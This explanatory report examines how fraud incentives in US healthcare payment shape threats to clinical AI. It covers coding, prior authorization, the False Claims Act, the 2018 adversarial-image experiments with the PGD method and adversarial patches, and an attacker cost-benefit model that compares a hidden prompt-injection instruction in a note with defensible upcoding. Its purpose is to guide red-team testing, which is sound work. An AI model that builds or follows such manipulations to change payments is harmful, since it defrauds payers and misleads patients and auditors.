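# Healthcare fraud incentives as a guide to threats against clinical AI

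## How medical payment works and where AI enters it

Healthcare fraud is deception that gets a payer to pay money it does not owe. A payer is a private insurer or a public programme, such as Medicare (the US federal scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over) or Medicaid (which covers people on low incomes). A provider is a clinician, hospital or company that delivers care and bills for it. The provider's request for payment is called a claim.

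Payers rarely see the care they pay for and rely on documents instead. A clinician writes a note, a coder translates it into standard codes, and a computer calculates the payment from those codes. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps with each step, and whoever controls an AI tool's input can often change the payment. Past fraud cases show who has tampered with the documents, how they did it and how much they made, which can help people who test medical AI decide which attacks to try first.

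Traditional Medicare covered 6.5 million inpatient stays in 2024, at a cost of $104.6 billion, according to Binkowski, Fout and colleagues (2026), analysts at the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

### One hospital stay, from note to audit

Suppose a 74-year-old woman on traditional Medicare goes into hospital with pneumonia. Her doctors treat her and write notes on what they found. After she goes home, a coder employed by the hospital reads the notes and picks codes for her diagnoses and procedures. According to MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (revised 2025), the codes cover one principal diagnosis (the main problem that required a hospital bed), up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures. The hospital sends the codes to Medicare on a claim.

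Medicare then assigns the stay to one of 772 diagnosis groups. Simple pneumonia has three: one for patients who also have a major complication or accompanying illness, one for patients with a lesser one, and one for patients with neither. The *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, defines these three groups.

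Each group has a weight, which reflects how costly such patients usually are, and Medicare multiplies the weight by a base rate. For fiscal year 2026 the base rates were $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, $7,277 together. Take two invented weights, 0.8 for pneumonia alone and 1.3 for pneumonia with a major complication. The hospital gets $5,822 in one case and $9,460 in the other, before adjustments for local wages, teaching and low-income patients. One secondary diagnosis is worth $3,638. A second major complication would add nothing, because the stay is already in the top group. (Current rates are slightly higher: Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports a 2.3% increase from October 1, 2026.)

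The payer can still audit the claim, before or after paying it. A reviewer asks for the medical record and checks whether the notes support the codes. If they do not, the payer refuses payment or takes the money back. The weakness of this check is that the hospital supplied both the codes and the notes. Working only from these documents, a reviewer can spot a claimed complication that is missing from the record much more easily than one that somebody falsely wrote into it.

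### Four payment rules and what they reward

A provider's gain from a false or generous document depends on the payment rule. The dollar amounts in the examples below are invented, except for the pneumonia payment, which uses Medicare's real base rate.

Under **fee-for-service** payment, the payer pays separately for every visit, test and procedure. This rewards doctors for doing more and for reporting their work as more complex than it was. If an ordinary office visit pays $90 and a complex one pays $130, a doctor who reports 20 ordinary visits as complex ones in a day earns an extra $800.

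In the pneumonia example, the hospital receives **a fixed sum per diagnosis group**. It keeps whatever it does not spend, so it gains from recording a sicker patient and from giving her less care. If the $5,822 stay costs $5,000 to provide, the hospital keeps $822, and sending the patient home a day early might add another $600. Medicare has adjusted the rule in several ways. MedPAC describes one adjustment that cuts the payment when a hospital transfers a patient to another hospital well before the typical length of stay. Another applies to extraordinarily expensive stays. Medicare pays 80% of most such costs above a threshold, which in 2026 is $40,397 above the normal payment. Each adjustment changes what is worth misreporting, because payment can now also depend on where the patient goes and what costs the hospital reports.

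**Risk-adjusted payment.** Many Medicare patients belong to private plans, known as Medicare Advantage, and the government pays these plans a monthly amount per member. Risk adjustment pays a plan more for members whose recorded diagnoses, usually supplied by a clinician, predict higher costs. Without it, plans would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. Say the base payment is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis of chronic lung disease raises it by 20%. Recording that diagnosis brings the plan an extra $2,400 a year, whether or not anyone treats the disease.

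Some treatments require prior authorization, which means the provider must get the payer's approval before giving them. If an operation costs $12,000, approval brings the provider that much revenue, and refusal saves the payer the same amount, at least until the patient appeals or needs other care. The provider and the payer therefore want opposite decisions based on the same records.

### Fraud, abuse, error and lawful optimization

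Upcoding means reporting a more serious diagnosis or a more expensive service than the facts support, regardless of how this happens.

The hospital can collect $3,638 more for the pneumonia patient by adding a major complication to her claim. It is entitled to the money if she had the complication and her doctor treated it but left it out of the notes, then corrected the record after a documentation specialist noticed. This is lawful revenue optimization, and hospitals pay staff and software companies to do it. If a coder mistook an illness from years ago for a current one, that is an honest error, and the hospital must return the money when it finds out. It is fraud if somebody recorded the complication knowing that she did not have it.

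Abuse is the vaguest of the usual categories. It generally covers billing that violates payment rules or departs from sound medical practice and costs the payer money, without proof that the biller knowingly deceived anyone. An example might be a hospital that routinely labels borderline test results as major complications, using criteria few doctors would accept.

The claim form can be identical in all of these cases, even though the patient's actual condition and what people knew about it differ. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, add a harder case, in which each code is truthful but the combination produces an unusually high payment. So a tester who gets an AI tool to suggest a costlier code also has to know whether that code was right before counting it as a fault.

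### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act is the main civil law against defrauding the US government. The statute, listed as *False claims* in the U.S. Code, holds liable anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented" a false claim for payment, or who knowingly makes a false record that matters to such a claim. The words "causes to be presented" extend liability to people who never send a bill themselves, which could include software suppliers.

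Under the Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, as well as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether the information is true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. A hospital that ignores repeated warnings that its coding software invents diagnoses may not know that any particular claim is false, but a court could still find that it acted recklessly. An honest error can also lead to a violation, because the Act covers people who knowingly and improperly avoid repaying money they owe, including overpayments.

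A violator owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each violation. The penalty is currently $14,308 to $28,619, according to *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of the federal rules. Agencies normally raise these penalties every year, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told them to keep the 2025 levels because a government shutdown had prevented collection of the price data the law requires.

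A hospital that knowingly overcharged $3,638 on the pneumonia claim would owe $10,914 in damages plus the penalty, for a total of $25,222 to $39,533, or roughly seven to eleven times its gain. For an office visit overbilled by $40, the minimum is $14,428, about 360 times the gain. These multiples apply only if someone detects and proves the conduct. A court may reduce the damages to double the loss if the violator cooperates fully and reports the matter within 30 days of learning of it, before any case has begun and before knowing of an investigation.

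Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, and most who do are insiders. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* reports a record 1,297 of these whistleblower suits that year, and more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act. That total is a poor measure of proved healthcare fraud because it covers every kind of federal spending. It also includes settlements, in which defendants usually admit nothing, and judgments still on appeal, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen Pharmaceuticals.

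The Act protects federal money, including money that passes through a contractor such as a Medicare Advantage plan. Other laws cover fraud involving a private insurer's own money.

### Where AI sits in the payment chain

| Step | Who supplies the input | Who gains from the output | AI tools in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Patients, clinicians, scanners and laboratories | Providers gain from findings that justify treatment, payers from findings that do not | Diagnostic models |
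| Clinical note | The clinician and patient, by talking | Providers and Medicare Advantage plans gain from more serious recorded illness | Ambient scribes |
| Coding | The note | Providers and Medicare Advantage plans gain from costlier codes | Coding tools |
| Prior authorization | The provider's request and the payer's criteria | Providers gain from approval, payers from refusal | Drafting tools for providers, review tools for payers |
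| Claim review and audit | The provider's claim and records | Providers gain from payment without questions, payers from refusals and recoveries | Claim-screening models |

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note, sometimes with suggested codes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by Ilana Graetz and a co-author at Emory University, used data from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. Of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic in June 2025, 62.6% belonged to a health system that had adopted a scribe or was installing one. After adjustment for other differences, the rate was 28.8% for for-profit hospitals and 70.2% for nonprofit ones, which suggests that the pursuit of revenue is not the only reason for adoption.

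Clinicians who have an AI scribe don't always use it. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that one large health system gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and that by the end of March it had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes. In Britain, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* were using one in August 2025. About a third of those users said errors occurred often or always, so a false diagnosis can get into a note without anyone intending it.

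Coding and billing tools are spreading too. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, which estimates likely outcomes from patient data, in 2024. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. Use for billing rose by 25 percentage points in a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. Generative AI, which writes text, was part of the record system at 31.5% of hospitals in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 physicians in which AI use had more than doubled in three years. There are early signs that AI scribes affect billing.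 *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* cites two analyses that link them to a modest rise in the units that determine physicians' fees.

These surveys cover hospitals and doctors but not payers. In prior authorization, AI can draft the provider's request and help the payer assess it, and automated denials are already in dispute. Payers also use models to flag suspicious claims. *Artificial intelligence in health insurance fraud detection* (Al-Ansary, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of such models and found reported accuracy between 75% and 99.4%. These figures overstate how well the models detect fraud, because fraudulent claims are rare. If one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that approves every claim is 99% accurate. Few of the studies examined how screening performs in real use.

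Diagnostic models can affect payment indirectly, by interpreting tests. As Finlayson and colleagues point out, insurers often require a particular test result as proof of a diagnosis before they pay. Security researchers have studied these models most. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that about 36% of 109 studies on the security and privacy of healthcare AI dealt with diagnosis from images. Yet when they asked 106 US healthcare workers where AI was in use, 64.2% named features of the record system, 47.2% named administrative work, and few named imaging.

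### Terms from security testing

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can change and what they know. For the pneumonia claim, one entry might be a hospital manager who wants stays assigned to the top payment group, can change the templates that doctors use for their notes, and knows the payment rules but not how the coding software works. An entry like this is an attacker profile when it is based on a documented type of fraud and the payment rule behind it.

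Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would. One method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Another is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a referral letter, and the model follows them. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, designed to produce a chosen output.

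The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the output the attacker intended. If 60 of 100 attempts get a coding tool to suggest a higher-paying billing code, the rate is 60%. It does not measure whether a coder would accept the suggestion, whether the payer would pay, or whether an auditor would notice.

### How far American evidence carries

Most of the evidence connecting payment rules, fraud and medical AI is American, but China produced the most studies of claim screening in Al-Ansary's review, ahead of the United States and India. Al-Ansary warns that many of the screening models depend on one country's payment system and coding practices and may not work elsewhere.

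Incentives for fraud also depend on how a country pays for care. A clinic with a fixed annual budget earns nothing extra by describing a visit as complex, and a health service without competing private plans may have no use for risk adjustment. A red team that built its tests around the three pneumonia groups would learn little about fraud in a country that does not pay hospitals by diagnosis. But testing whether hidden text can get a treatment approved would be useful wherever a payer lets software influence that decision.

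## The argument that fraud incentives make medical AI a target

Before 2018, discussion of attacks on machine-learning models centred on systems such as self-driving cars. In a 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that people had an unusually strong reason to attack medical models, because so much money depends on medical data. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) repeated the argument for doctors and policymakers in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*.

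The argument has five steps:

1. Large sums of money depend on diagnosis codes and test results.
2. Some of the people who supply or judge those codes and results already shade them for financial reasons.
3. Algorithms will decide a growing share of payments.
4. Whoever supplies an algorithm's input can shape it to change the output.
5. Therefore, people will manipulate the models that affect payment.

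There is good evidence for the first four claims. The last does not follow from them, because someone who could manipulate a model may have an easier way to get the money.

### The money, and the people who already shade the record

The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, or 17.8% of its economy. According to Finlayson and colleagues, most of the data in electronic health records exists to justify payments. Finlayson and colleagues also cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval, and regulators increasingly accept medical images as evidence that a drug works. A company that could bias how software measures tumors in a drug trial might gain far more than a clinic that overbills.

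Nobody knows how much of this money goes to fraud. The 2018 preprint cites an estimate of up to $272 billion for 2011. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) puts fraud at 3% to 10% of US health spending, which it gives as $59 billion to $84 billion. The percentages and dollar amounts are inconsistent, since 3% of the 2016 total is already $99 billion. The argument does not need a national total, though, because each insurance claim creates its own incentive for fraud.

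Evidence that people shade medical records ranges from serious crime to ordinary office practice. A court sentenced a Florida dermatologist to 22 years in prison after he performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. At the lawful end, Finlayson and colleagues found in 2019 that a medical society's website advised doctors not to report one true diagnosis for certain patients, because insurers were likely to reject it. The society suggested reporting the specific illnesses behind the diagnosis instead. Every code on such a claim is accurate, and the patient may benefit as much as the doctor. *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019) adds that hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing and that some were already buying software to optimize it.

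Payers have incentives too. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019), an essay critical of the *Science* article, Slee quotes an allegation that some insurers routinely deny covered services and approve them only on appeal, knowing that many doctors lack the time to appeal. The 2018 preprint describes a hypothetical insurer that must cover eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic eye disease. The insurer could reduce operations without changing its policy by tampering with the images of mild cases.

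### Payments that depend on an image model

In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would start to require an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses. A year later, Finlayson's FAQ explicitly described the attacks on medical images as hypothetical, because he could not find an insurer or regulator that used image models to approve anything. But insurers already used machine learning to approve or deny claims on a first pass, so the *Science* article dealt more with billing than the preprint had.

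Dental insurers now use image models in this way. MIT News' *Taking the guesswork out of dental care with artificial intelligence* reported in June 2022 that Overjet, which makes software for reading dental X-rays, had started by helping insurers process claims, and that its users included Guardian and Delta Dental. According to Overjet, the software can measure how much of a tooth is damaged and compare the result with the insurer's criteria for a crown. Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform* says that the platform automatically approves claims that meet the insurer's guidelines. Overjet's own figures, on its product page *AI*, put the scale at more than 350 procedure codes and 100 million insured people.

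Human reviewers still handle many claims. When Anthem, another insurer, began using software to compare X-rays, gum measurements and dentists' explanations with its plan rules, it told brokers in *We’re adding augmented intelligence to improve dental claim processing* that people could intervene at any point. At Delta Dental of Michigan, a program has screened claims for deep cleaning since 2023 and sends reviewers the ones most likely to fail the guidelines, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy*.

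Suppose an insurer pays $1,100 for a crown if at least half of the tooth is decayed, and its software approves clear cases without a human reviewer. If the software reads the decay as 48%, the X-ray goes to a reviewer who may refuse the claim. The dentist would therefore gain from any change that raises the reading to 52%, including a slightly different camera angle, because the insurer would then pay at once.

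Dentists can also use software to check an X-ray before they send it to an insurer. Overjet (2025) sells dental offices a tool that reads X-rays and recommends billing codes, and advertises that it checks the images against the code before a claim goes out. This is lawful and should prevent honest mistakes. But if the dentist's tool and the insurer's tool give similar readings, the dentist can find out in advance which of several X-rays will pass.

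Elsewhere in healthcare, payers are also using more AI, though much of it involves claims data and text. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes growing use throughout claims review, and PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports that insurers now use AI to help decide which treatments to approve in advance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) hopes to use AI to stop suspicious payments before they go out, according to ADA News' *ADA raises concerns about CMS CRUSH initiative proposals affecting dentistry*. Patients have started using AI to appeal denials, according to Semuels's *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (2026).

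### The 2018 experiment

To show that medical models were vulnerable, Finlayson and colleagues built three image classifiers and attacked them. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. They built each from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images.

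They used two kinds of attack. The first, projected gradient descent, makes many tiny changes across a whole image. Each round follows one formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the image after t rounds, θ stands for the model's fixed internal settings, and y is the correct label. A round works like this:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss, L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label.
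2. For every pixel, work out whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. This is the gradient, ∇ₓL, and the method keeps only its sign.
3. Move every pixel by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. This is the projection, Π.

The researchers ran 20 rounds and let no pixel's value change by more than 0.02, a difference people could not see. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel that starts at 0.50 must end between 0.48 and 0.52.

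Such small changes can have a large effect because they all push the model's output the same way. A very simple model might multiply each of 50,000 pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and add up the results. Moving every pixel by 0.02 in the harmful direction changes the total by 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but researchers generally attribute their weakness to parts that behave like this sum.

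The second attack placed a visible patch on the image. The researchers tried each patch on the whole training set at random positions and angles, adjusting it until it pushed the model toward the chosen answer as reliably as possible. The same patch then works on any image, so an eye doctor could in theory stick one on the camera lens without altering any computer files.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. For the black-box attack, where the attacker lacks this access, the researchers trained a separate model, designed the attack against it, and then used the altered images on the original target. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

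| Images given to the model | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Pixel changes, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Pixel changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

White-box pixel changes made all three models misclassify every image, with an average confidence of 100%. In one example, the skin model went from more than 99% confident that a mole was benign to 100% confident that it was malignant.

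The researchers also pasted in natural patches, made from real images, to check whether any patch would fool the model by covering part of the picture or by showing it a piece of a real melanoma. They chose those that the model had most confidently assigned to the target class. Accuracy fell by about 3 points for chest X-rays and 20 for skin, far less than with the adversarial patches. Most of the drop caused by the adversarial patches therefore came from their careful design, although the result for skin suggests that crude pasting can sometimes work.

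The black-box results probably overstate what an outsider could do, because the stand-in model had the same architecture as the target. Finlayson and colleagues defend this choice by noting that most successful medical image models use one of a few standard networks and that developers often publish which one they used. An attacker who had to guess the design of an insurer's private model would probably do worse. The experiment also ended with the model's answer, so it did not test whether an insurer would have paid.

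Later work repeated the basic finding. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports that changing a single pixel could alter the result for nearly every type of medical image tested. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) extends the work to text models, using attacks intended to make them recommend unnecessary scans. Projected gradient descent was still the most common way to find invisible changes in 2024, according to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*.

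The weakness is hard to fix. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues noted that the general defenses then available made models less accurate, which in medicine means more wrong diagnoses for honest patients. Hospitals are also slow to update software, and in 2013 most American ones still used a 1978 edition of the diagnosis codes.

### What counts as an attack

A narrow definition of an adversarial example is an input that the model handled correctly until someone made a change too small for people to notice. A broader definition covers any input that someone supplied to steer the model, regardless of the size of the change.

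The broad idea goes back to research on spam by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004). In *Adversarial Classification*, they studied spammers who got past email filters by adding innocent words to their messages, and they listed fraud detection among the fields with the same problem. They described the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can change parts of a message at a cost. The adversary looks for the cheapest changes that will get the message through and makes them only if they cost less than the message will earn. The changes can be obvious to any reader, as long as the message still sells the product.

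Their model assumed that the adversary knows exactly how the classifier works. A year later, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and worked out how an attacker could learn enough about a simple classifier to get past it.

By 2018 many researchers had narrowed their attention to invisible changes in images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that "what is important about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it". They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an invisible change and found no convincing case. In many papers, researchers justified their work with the example of someone subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could knock the sign over instead.

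Finlayson's FAQ widens the broad definition slightly. Gilmer and colleagues required that the attacker intend to make the model err, whereas Finlayson counts any method of crafting data to influence the algorithm that processes it, including finding a genuine image by trial and error. The table applies both definitions to a doctor who wants an insurer's model to approve the removal of a mole.

| What the doctor submits | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Is the evidence false? |
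|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's photograph with invisible pixel changes | Attack | Attack | Yes |
| The most alarming of ten genuine photographs | No attack | Attack | No |
| Another patient's photograph | No attack | Attack | Yes |
| One accurate code in place of another accurate code | No attack | Attack | No |

Whether attacks on medical AI are already happening depends largely on the definition of "attack". In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge attack in healthcare, but that cruder versions were "extremely common". They meant upcoding and selective billing, which most people would not recognize as attacks on AI.

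Slee argues that this definition of an attack is too broad, because it would also mean that anyone who polishes a résumé is attacking the software that sorts job applications. Doctors often have to change what they enter because an automated system has made a mistake, and Slee calls these changes workarounds. An attack changes a right answer to a wrong one and a workaround does the reverse, but when specialists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, nobody can tell which has occurred. He also thinks that treating doctors as the likely attackers amounts to taking the insurer's side.

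He is right that the input alone cannot settle the matter. The *Science* article describes a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller and words the record so that an insurer's risk model will allow it. Dalvi and colleagues' game excludes this case because only guilty parties change their inputs. Later research on strategic classification drops that restriction. But a tester who starts from cases with an agreed diagnosis can count separately how often a change produces an unjustified payment and how often it corrects an unjustified refusal.

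### Submitting a different picture

The main objection to the 2018 argument is that there are easier ways to commit fraud than making invisible changes to an image's pixels. A dermatologist who wants approval to remove a harmless mole can send the insurer a photograph of someone else's melanoma, or lie in the written note, without knowing anything about machine learning.

Finlayson and colleagues noted that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs can identify a person almost as well as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones or searching its files for the same image under another name. An image with tiny pixel changes would pass both checks because it comes from the right patient. The *Science* article predicts that fraudsters would begin by swapping photographs, insurers would respond with audits and matching software,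 and fraudsters would then move on to pixel changes.

Dentistry has already reached the first two stages. Pearl, which sells matching software to insurers, alleged in a release carried by InsuranceNewsNet that one provider had submitted the same patient's X-rays 18 times and that several had used identical X-rays for patients of very different ages. Pearl's chief executive said in another release on InsuranceNewsNet that a human reviewer would rarely notice, because the X-rays are real and the reviewer would have to remember seeing them before. Becker's Dental's *How AI is being used to stop dental insurance fraud* reports that Liberty Dental Plan, which works with Pearl, considers 17% to 20% of its claims fraudulent. In Delta Dental's *The intelligent future of dental insurance*, the company's chief dental officer describes the same use of AI, to recognize an X-ray that a dentist submitted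 for another patient the year before.

It is less clear that fraudsters would turn to changing pixels next. Matching software recognizes only images already in its files, so a photograph of a new patient's melanoma would get past it. The software also doesn't detect lies in the text. An executive at Delta Dental of Massachusetts told Dentistry Today's *Ask the Expert* that fraudsters had become more sophisticated as detection technology improved, and her example was dentists who overstate the size of fillings.

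In his FAQ, Finlayson also replies that doctors and companies would hesitate, for legal and moral reasons, to send an insurer an image of the wrong patient. He expects many would be comfortable rotating or rescaling an image, or choosing the most favorable of the many images a clinic often takes. This is plausible, but it is a weak reason to expect pixel attacks. Adding calculated noise to a patient's X-ray is also "overt fraud", in the words of the *Science* article, and the altered file would be strong evidence of intent. The legal risk makes both swapping images and changing pixels less attractive than selecting among genuine images, which a doctor can explain as ordinary judgment.

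In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a defense in which an imaging device would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, when it takes a picture. Investigators could then compare that hash with the hash of the file the model received. The comparison would expose pixel changes, but it would not reveal a patch on the lens or a favorable choice among ten untouched photographs. Slee objects that the same control would also stop honest workarounds and leave doctors less room for judgment.

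### How serious the threat looked, then and since

Finlayson did not think adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. "Nowhere close!" he wrote in the FAQ. He worried first about models that fail on new kinds of patients, pick up accidental patterns in their training data, discriminate, or lead to overdiagnosis. He also doubited that many people would attack diagnostic software to hurt patients, since ways to hack pacemakers had existed for over a decade and few people seemed motivated to use them. He raised the subject partly because the hospital and insurance executives investing in machine learning had generally never heard of adversarial examples.

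He suggested asking whether the person who sends data to a model wants something different from the person who runs it. In many cases they want the same thing. A hospital that uses a model to find collapsed lungs in its own emergency room has little reason to give it misleading data, but it might if an insurer used that model to decide whether to pay the hospital.

No one is yet known to have changed the pixels of a medical image to get money from a payer. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of attacks on eye-care models, called the 2018 eye-surgery scenario hypothetical. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the changes are invisible and a payer without the original image cannot compare the two versions.

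Amador Medina and colleagues describe fraud cases that do involve AI. In a 2025 federal crackdown, the government said that foreign groups had used AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients giving consent. In a case against the insurer Troy Health, the Justice Department said that the company had used an AI platform to enroll more than 300 people in a single day without their knowledge. In both accounts, AI helped produce false evidence of consent or false enrollments, and nobody needed to make a medical model misread an image.

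## How an attacker weighs gain, cost and risk

Someone who wants to cheat a payer can tamper with a model's input, lie in a note or bill for a visit that never happened. Economists usually analyze such choices with a theory that Gary Becker published in 1968. His essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), assumes that a person commits an offense if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but face different benefits and costs.

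Becker wrote the expected benefit as:

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Y is the income from the offense, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about the average result, the formula simplifies to Y − p·f. Suppose a doctor makes $1,000 from a false claim and has a 2% chance of losing $20,000. The doctor's expected gain is $1,000 − 0.02 × $20,000 = $600.

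How much a penalty deters someone also depends on their attitude to risk. A 2% chance of losing $20,000 and a 20% chance of losing $2,000 both cost $400 on average, but a doctor who dislikes risk will fear the first more, while one who likes risk will fear the second more. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally think the likelihood of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the sentence. In his theory, this implies that offenders like risk. The statistics he cited in support covered seven felonies, such as robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence about hospital executives.

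A false claim worth $600 is a bad choice for a doctor who could make $900 with a simpler lie, or $700 by spending the same hour with patients. Similarly, an attack on a medical model has to earn more than the attacker's other options to be worthwhile.

### Expected gain from one attempt

An attack on a medical model has two stages, because the attacker must change the model's output and then get someone to pay for the change. The expected gain is the average profit from one attempt after costs and the risk of getting caught:

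E = q·s·G − k − d·L

- q is the chance that the attempt changes the model's output.
- s is the chance that the payer then pays for the change.
- G is the extra payment.
- k is the cost of the attempt.
- d is the chance that someone catches the attacker.
- L is what the attacker loses in that case, including any money repaid.

The table compares two ways to get an extra $300 from a payer that uses a model to read medical notes. All the figures are invented.

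| | Hidden instruction to the model | Defensible extra diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the output (q) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the payer pays (s) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Extra payment (G) | $300 | $300 |
| Cost of the attempt (k) | $5 | $2 |
| Chance of getting caught (d) | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Loss if caught (L) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Average extra payment (q·s·G) | $135 | $81 |
| Average loss from getting caught (d·L) | $250 | $5 |
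| **Expected gain (E)** | **−$120** | **$74** |

The hidden instruction changes the output three times as often as the extra diagnosis, but it loses the attacker $120 per attempt, while the extra diagnosis earns $74. A tester who ranked the two by attack success rate would wrongly put the hidden instruction first.

The difference comes mostly from d. Hidden text, like an altered image, is strong evidence of intent once a person finds it, whereas a doctor can defend a diagnosis based on a borderline test result. Recording that diagnosis could be lawful, abusive or fraudulent, depending on the facts. The $5,000 loss is an average over very different outcomes. A payer may only take its money back, but a penalty under the False Claims Act would cost far more.

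The formula treats each attempt separately, so it understates the risk for people who cheat often. After 20 hidden instructions, the chance that none has been caught is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, compared with 98% for 20 extra diagnoses. Investigators who find one false claim are also likely to look for others, so L tends to grow with the number of past attempts.

Sometimes the provider also has to deliver care to collect the money. If a false statement gets approval for a $12,000 operation that costs the hospital $9,000 to perform, k includes the $9,000. Upcoding has no such cost, because the provider gives the same care and sends a bigger bill.

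### Access, money and scale

Security researchers have used similar arithmetic to explain why most internet users escape harm despite poor defenses. Herley argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that a criminal who wants money must make a profit on average across all attacks, including failed ones. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This occasionally works, but learning the names of a million dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

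Herley also distinguished getting into an account from getting money out of it. A thief with a stolen bank password can start a transfer, but the bank can usually reverse it, so the thief needs an accomplice to pass the money on in a form the bank cannot recover. Such accomplices are harder to find than stolen passwords. In the formula, stealing the password affects q and moving the money affects s. For an attack on a medical model, the attack success rate measures only q.

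The cost of each attempt depends on how many times the attacker can reuse the method. Herley called an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost. If it costs $20,000 to work out how to mislead a particular coding tool, a small clinic that uses the method on 20 claims spends $1,000 per claim, which is more than a $300 gain would cover. A hospital chain that uses it on 20,000 suitable claims spends $1 per claim.

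An attack that reaches many targets is easier to notice, and healthcare fraud has a similar problem. In *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026) found unusually uniform patterns of care at home health agencies that shared the traits of agencies prosecuted by federal strike forces. A hospital that puts the same helpful sentence into 20,000 notes lowers k but may raise d.

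### Whether providers respond to penalties

There is good evidence that large healthcare companies respond to the risk of a lawsuit. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined several successful whistleblower cases over Medicare fraud. The settlements totaled $1.9 billion, though they do not by themselves prove the allegations. He estimates that the deterrent effect saved Medicare nearly $19 billion.

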